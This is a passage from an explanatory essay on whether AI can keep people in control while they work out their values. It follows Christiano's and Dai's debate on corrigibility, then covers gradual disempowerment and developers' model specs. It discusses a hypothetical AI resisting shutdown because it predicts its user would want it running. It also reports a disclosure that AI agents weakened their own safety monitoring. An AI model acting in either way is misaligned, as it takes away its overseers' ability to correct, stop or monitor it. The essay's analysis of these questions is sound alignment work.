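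However, keeping options open can be a competitive disadvantage. Joe Carlsmith describes agents with "locust-like" values, who want only to consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner. Someone who may want to use the galaxy later can't do the same without destroying what they are competing for, and a locust has no interest in an agreement to slow down. Locusts might still lose if defenders have the advantage in space, since they couldn't easily take galaxies that others already held. One commenter thought such an advantage about 80 percent likely.

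### What can go wrong during the wait

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail but still concluded that it was mostly true. One reviewer praised the list and drew the opposite conclusion. Some of the failures, such as the difficulty of building trustworthy AI at all, would hurt even people who knew exactly what they wanted. Others are more serious for people who haven't yet decided what they want.

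One reason this knowledge could matter is that people are fragile. A machine that makes paperclips can carry on after every human has died, but Nora's AI can't carry on for her if only she could have worked out how to use what it has gathered. If the chance of a disaster that kills everyone is one in a thousand each year, the chance over a century of waiting is about 10 percent. An AI that already knew people's considered values could still act on them after such a disaster. That would be a small consolation to someone who mainly wants to stay alive, but it would matter more to someone who cares about what happens in distant galaxies.

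Persuasion is another threat. Something like the paperclip advertisement could change Nora's goal while leaving everyone alive and rich, and her AI might then hand over everything it has saved to serve the new goal. The problem gets worse if some values are easier to argue for than others, because people who are still undecided become worth competing for.

People could stop competing until they have decided what they want, but nearly everyone would have to agree to this. Christiano later suggested instead that AI systems do the competing while people think about their goals, protected from its influence. It is unclear how complete this separation could be. Nora needs to talk to other people to think well, and some of them will repeat arguments that a rival AI designed. If her AI screens every conversation, it becomes the strongest influence on what she concludes.

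Some researchers hope that AI will be able to recognise philosophy written to persuade rather than to find the truth. Nobody has shown how to train an AI to do this. The training would need reliable examples of good philosophy, and people disagree about which philosophy is good.

People's values can drift even when no one is trying to persuade them. Dai worries that people will notice this danger and overreact by asking their AI systems to protect their present values from change. Someone who can't tell drift from philosophical progress would then prevent both. The three basic facts don't help distinguish the two, because both leave the person alive and in charge of their AI.

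Some people may also hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems a good idea at the time, which Christiano says particularly concerns him. An AI that knew they would regret this could warn them, but one that knew only the three basic facts could still warn them that they were about to lose control, which in this case is nearly as good.

Finally, some decisions can't wait. A doctor treating an unconscious patient has to decide today whether to use a ventilator, even though the patient's earlier wishes may be out of date. If the doctor uses it, the patient may later be able to say that was the wrong choice, but without it the patient will die. A rule of always keeping options open would therefore favour the ventilator every time, even for people who would consider the extra weeks the worst of their lives.

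The same problem could arise on a much larger scale. If the first civilisation to launch space probes gets to keep whatever the probes reach, people who stop to reflect will arrive second. An AI could launch early and decide later what to do with the galaxies, so the assumption may hold here. It fails when an action can't be separated from its purpose, as with parenthood. Pettigrew can't spend 20 years gaining flexible influence and then convert it into having raised a child.

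### Knowing what counts as terrible

The first basic fact is easy to state, but applying it may require some of the knowledge the AI lacks. Nearly everyone agrees that a massacre is terrible, but people agree much less about factory farming, and hardly at all about whether a computer program could suffer.

The cheapest way to run a business might be to use millions of simulated workers who might be conscious. A user might need years of thought to decide whether such workers matter morally. If the AI uses them in the meantime, it may do something the user later regards as an atrocity, and learning better afterwards wouldn't undo it. Dai raised a version of this case in reply to Christiano, suggesting that the best way for an unaligned AI to gain resources might involve an enormous amount of suffering inside its own computations.

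If the AI refuses, it may fall behind. How far depends on whether caution reduces its resources once or slows its growth every year. The table compares two cases in which the cautious side starts with 99 percent of all resources. In the first, it gives up a tenth of them at the start and then grows as fast as its rivals. In the second, it gives up nothing at first but grows by 6 percent a year while its rivals grow by 10 percent.

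| Time since the start | Share after a single loss of a tenth | Share with slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 98.9% | 94% |
| 100 years | 98.9% | 71% |
| 150 years | 98.9% | 28% |

A one-time sacrifice hardly matters, but permanently slower growth eventually means losing almost everything. The growth rates are invented and nobody can expect them to hold for 150 years, but any lasting difference eventually has the same effect. So the 2016 reply is much stronger if the hard moral questions are answered within a few decades than if people leave them open for centuries.

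Extreme caution also does harm. An AI that avoids anything its user might conceivably regret would refuse to help develop medicines that need animal tests, and people would die of diseases those medicines could have cured. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem, since the user may later consider that terrible too.

There are options between these extremes. People are very consistent about clear moral cases, so an AI could learn those quickly and be cautious only in doubtful ones. It could also ask before doing anything large or hard to reverse. How much the AI would lose by being cautious then depends on how often an action is both morally doubtful and very profitable. Using simulated workers would be both, but it may be an unusual case.

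People could also agree to ban the doubtful method for everyone until they know more. A rival that doesn't care about suffering has no reason of its own to join such an agreement. But a coalition with 99 percent of the world's resources could probably enforce the ban, at least if it acted early.

### Whether staying in control is a simple idea

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it keeps its users informed, in control and able to correct or stop it. In the comments on Christiano's post, Dai saw a basic tension between being corrigible and competing successfully. People make many mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't. An AI that respects those mistakes will do much worse than one that understands its users' real goals and pursues them with all its skill, especially if unaligned rivals are ready to take advantage.

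Christiano answered that the preferences he had in mind were broader than Dai supposed. He meant something more like making money for the user and keeping the user in control of the company and its profits than starting a car company because cars are profitable. The AI could then choose a business that the user would never have thought of.

Dai was not satisfied, because Christiano's earlier writings had described systems that learn much narrower preferences, such as wanting an appointment on Tuesday and not wanting to inconvenience anyone. Dai suspected that Christiano was using narrow preferences to argue that the AI would be safe, and broad ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano replied that the narrow systems were candidates for the distillation step. He said the AI that people finally use would learn from a much smarter amplified system, which would take into account everything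 the rivals know when judging which resources are worth having.

He then clarified that corrigibility concerns "short-term preferences-on-reflection", which changes the argument. A user may feel fully in control even when an AI has given them a false picture of the world, so the AI has to go by what the user would say about their situation if they understood it better, rather than by their present judgement.

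Issa Rice, another participant, found the phrase confusing and listed six things that "short-term" might mean. A preference could be short-term because it concerns the near future, because it is about the next action instead of some overall goal, or because the person hasn't thought about it for long. Christiano accepted the first two meanings but rejected the third, because he meant what people would want after ideal reflection.

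Abram Demski wondered whether such an AI would feed people sweets, because they like the taste and avoid sweets only to protect their later health. Christiano explained that the preferences concern what happens soon, but people rank near futures partly by what those futures lead to. He was thinking mainly of things like control, knowledge and resources.

This answers the worry about sweets, but it requires some of the knowledge the AI lacks. The second basic fact was supposed to be easy to grasp without knowing people's values-upon-reflection. If "control" means what people would call control after reflection, the AI needs to know the result of some reflection before it can act on that fact.

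How much of this knowledge an AI needs varies from case to case. Almost anyone would agree within a minute that a person watching a faked camera feed isn't in control. Deciding whether someone is still in control after an AI has changed their mind with a brilliant argument is as hard as telling advice from manipulation. An AI could keep to the clear cases by avoiding persuasive conversations with its user, but then it would withhold some very good advice.

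Rice further noticed that an AI following a user's reflective preferences will sometimes displease the actual user, because people change their minds when they reflect. Researchers originally introduced the idea of corrigibility so that people could always shut an AI down. Dai pointed out that if an AI decides its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it might resist when the real user tries to shut it down.

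Christiano replied that being corrigible differs from satisfying someone's reflective preferences. He thought it might be wise to make an AI always accept correction, even when the user would on reflection prefer otherwise, because this would be more robust. Comparing the harm from the two possible mistakes supports him. Suppose an AI is right 99 percent of the time when it predicts that its user will regret turning it off. Resisting is worthwhile on average only if a wrongful refusal is less than 99 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown. An unnecessary shutdown might lose the user a day's work, since they can turn the AI on again, but a wrongful refusal could leave a faulty AI running with nobody able to stop it.

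Dai's worry about competition remains. He asked what happens if the user doesn't realise that a resource is valuable, such as a strategic location or a technology with a long lead time. Christiano answered that the user only has to see that whatever rivals are gathering will probably be useful. Dai compared this to playing chess against a far stronger opponent. Seeing that the opponent has a better position doesn't help unless the player hands every move to an equally strong program that aims directly at winning.

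Handing over the moves is reasonable in chess because everyone agrees on what winning is. The user of a powerful AI would hand over decisions for a purpose that nobody has settled yet, and often couldn't check whether a particular move kept them in control. Christiano's reply works best if the AI can explain its major moves well enough for the user to veto them. If rivals move too fast for explanations, the second and third basic facts conflict, and the AI needs to know how much control its user would give up to keep a given amount of influence. This is knowledge about the user's values, and it is quite possibly slow to acquire.

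### Losing influence without losing a fight

The three basic facts describe what "we" want, but Nora's AI works for Nora. People could collectively lose control even if each person's AI served them faithfully. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues called one version of this loss of control "gradual disempowerment."

Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do most of these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people. This can happen without any AI rebelling. A company might replace its managers with AI because its competitors have done so, and a government might rely on AI advice because the advice is good. Each step may make sense to the people who take it, but they may later have little power to reverse the result.

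This threatens the plan to wait, because flexible influence is useful only if people still have it when they know what they want. Carlsmith suggests separating labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about, which usually go together. Parents who hire a security guard don't guard their children themselves, but the guard's work still serves the parents' values. He thinks human labour will eventually be wildly uncompetitive with AI, but that human values won't necessarily be. Like the parents, people could stay influential without doing the work, by owning what the AI systems produce.

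The arrangement works only if the parents can pay the guard and dismiss him. Ownership depends on courts and governments, which may also come to rely on AI. An AI that took the third basic fact seriously would treat the erosion of its user's legal rights as a loss of influence, and could warn the user or lobby against it. But one user's AI can't do much about a whole economy. If each user tells their AI to keep up with everyone else's, the AI systems may together produce a world none of the users would have chosen.

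A million AI systems that perfectly knew their own users' values-upon-reflection could still end up in a race that every user regretted. To avoid this, they would need a way to make binding agreements, and knowing that nearly everyone would rather not be powerless may be enough for that. Knowledge of people's values-upon-reflection matters more for setting the terms of an agreement, such as which decisions people should never hand over.

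In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that AI should maximise human empowerment. They give this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would make waiting much safer, but it conflicts with the instruction to fight as hard as possible for influence, unless the strongest competitors accept the limit too.

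### What developers ask of their models

Developers now write down how far their models should defer to people, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal rather than one for its models to pursue autonomously.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the five values in the new version is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for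 themselves.

The revised Spec, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also covers cases where a model can guess what someone will eventually think. A model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think more carefully. It can point out, for example, that they may regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI reasons that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own.

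This weakens the fourth premise in a way that Christiano's original reply didn't. If an AI knows a person's values-upon-reflection but isn't allowed to act on them until the person agrees, it will behave more like an AI that doesn't know them. Suppose an AI knew that Pettigrew would be glad he had adopted. Under OpenAI's rule, it couldn't start the adoption until he agreed, but it could tell him what it expected and why. The knowledge would make it a better adviser and might save him years of indecision. But it would make less difference to an AI that advised him than to one that ran his life for him.

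The rule helps less when nobody is available to agree, as with the unconscious patient, or when the decision affects people who aren't users. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If so, the Spec has the same weakness as the three basic facts, which give clear guidance when almost any decent policy would work, but much less when the missing knowledge matters.

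Under the new version, models should also actively support oversight, including attempts to correct them or shut them down, and report evidence that oversight has broken down. Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for its Claude models, emphasizes character and virtue more than rules. But in the January 2026 version, Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to prioritize not undermining human oversight. Its reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without anyone noticing, including the model itself.

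That reason makes deference more valuable the less people know about what an AI has learned. It also supports Christiano's view that staying correctable takes priority over having detailed knowledge. A model that seemed to understand human values very well but resisted correction would be safe only if it really did understand them that well, and people would have no safe way to find out.

All of this assumes that an AI which understands the basic facts will act on them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, which is evidence that understanding a rule does not ensure following it. Christiano had conceded the general point to Dai in 2019, writing that even if corrigibility is easy to learn, the AI still has to be trying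 to do the right thing. An AI that wasn't trying seemed to him the main way such a project would fail. Longer sessions with Nora would give her AI a better picture of what she wants but would not make it any more likely to try to do it.
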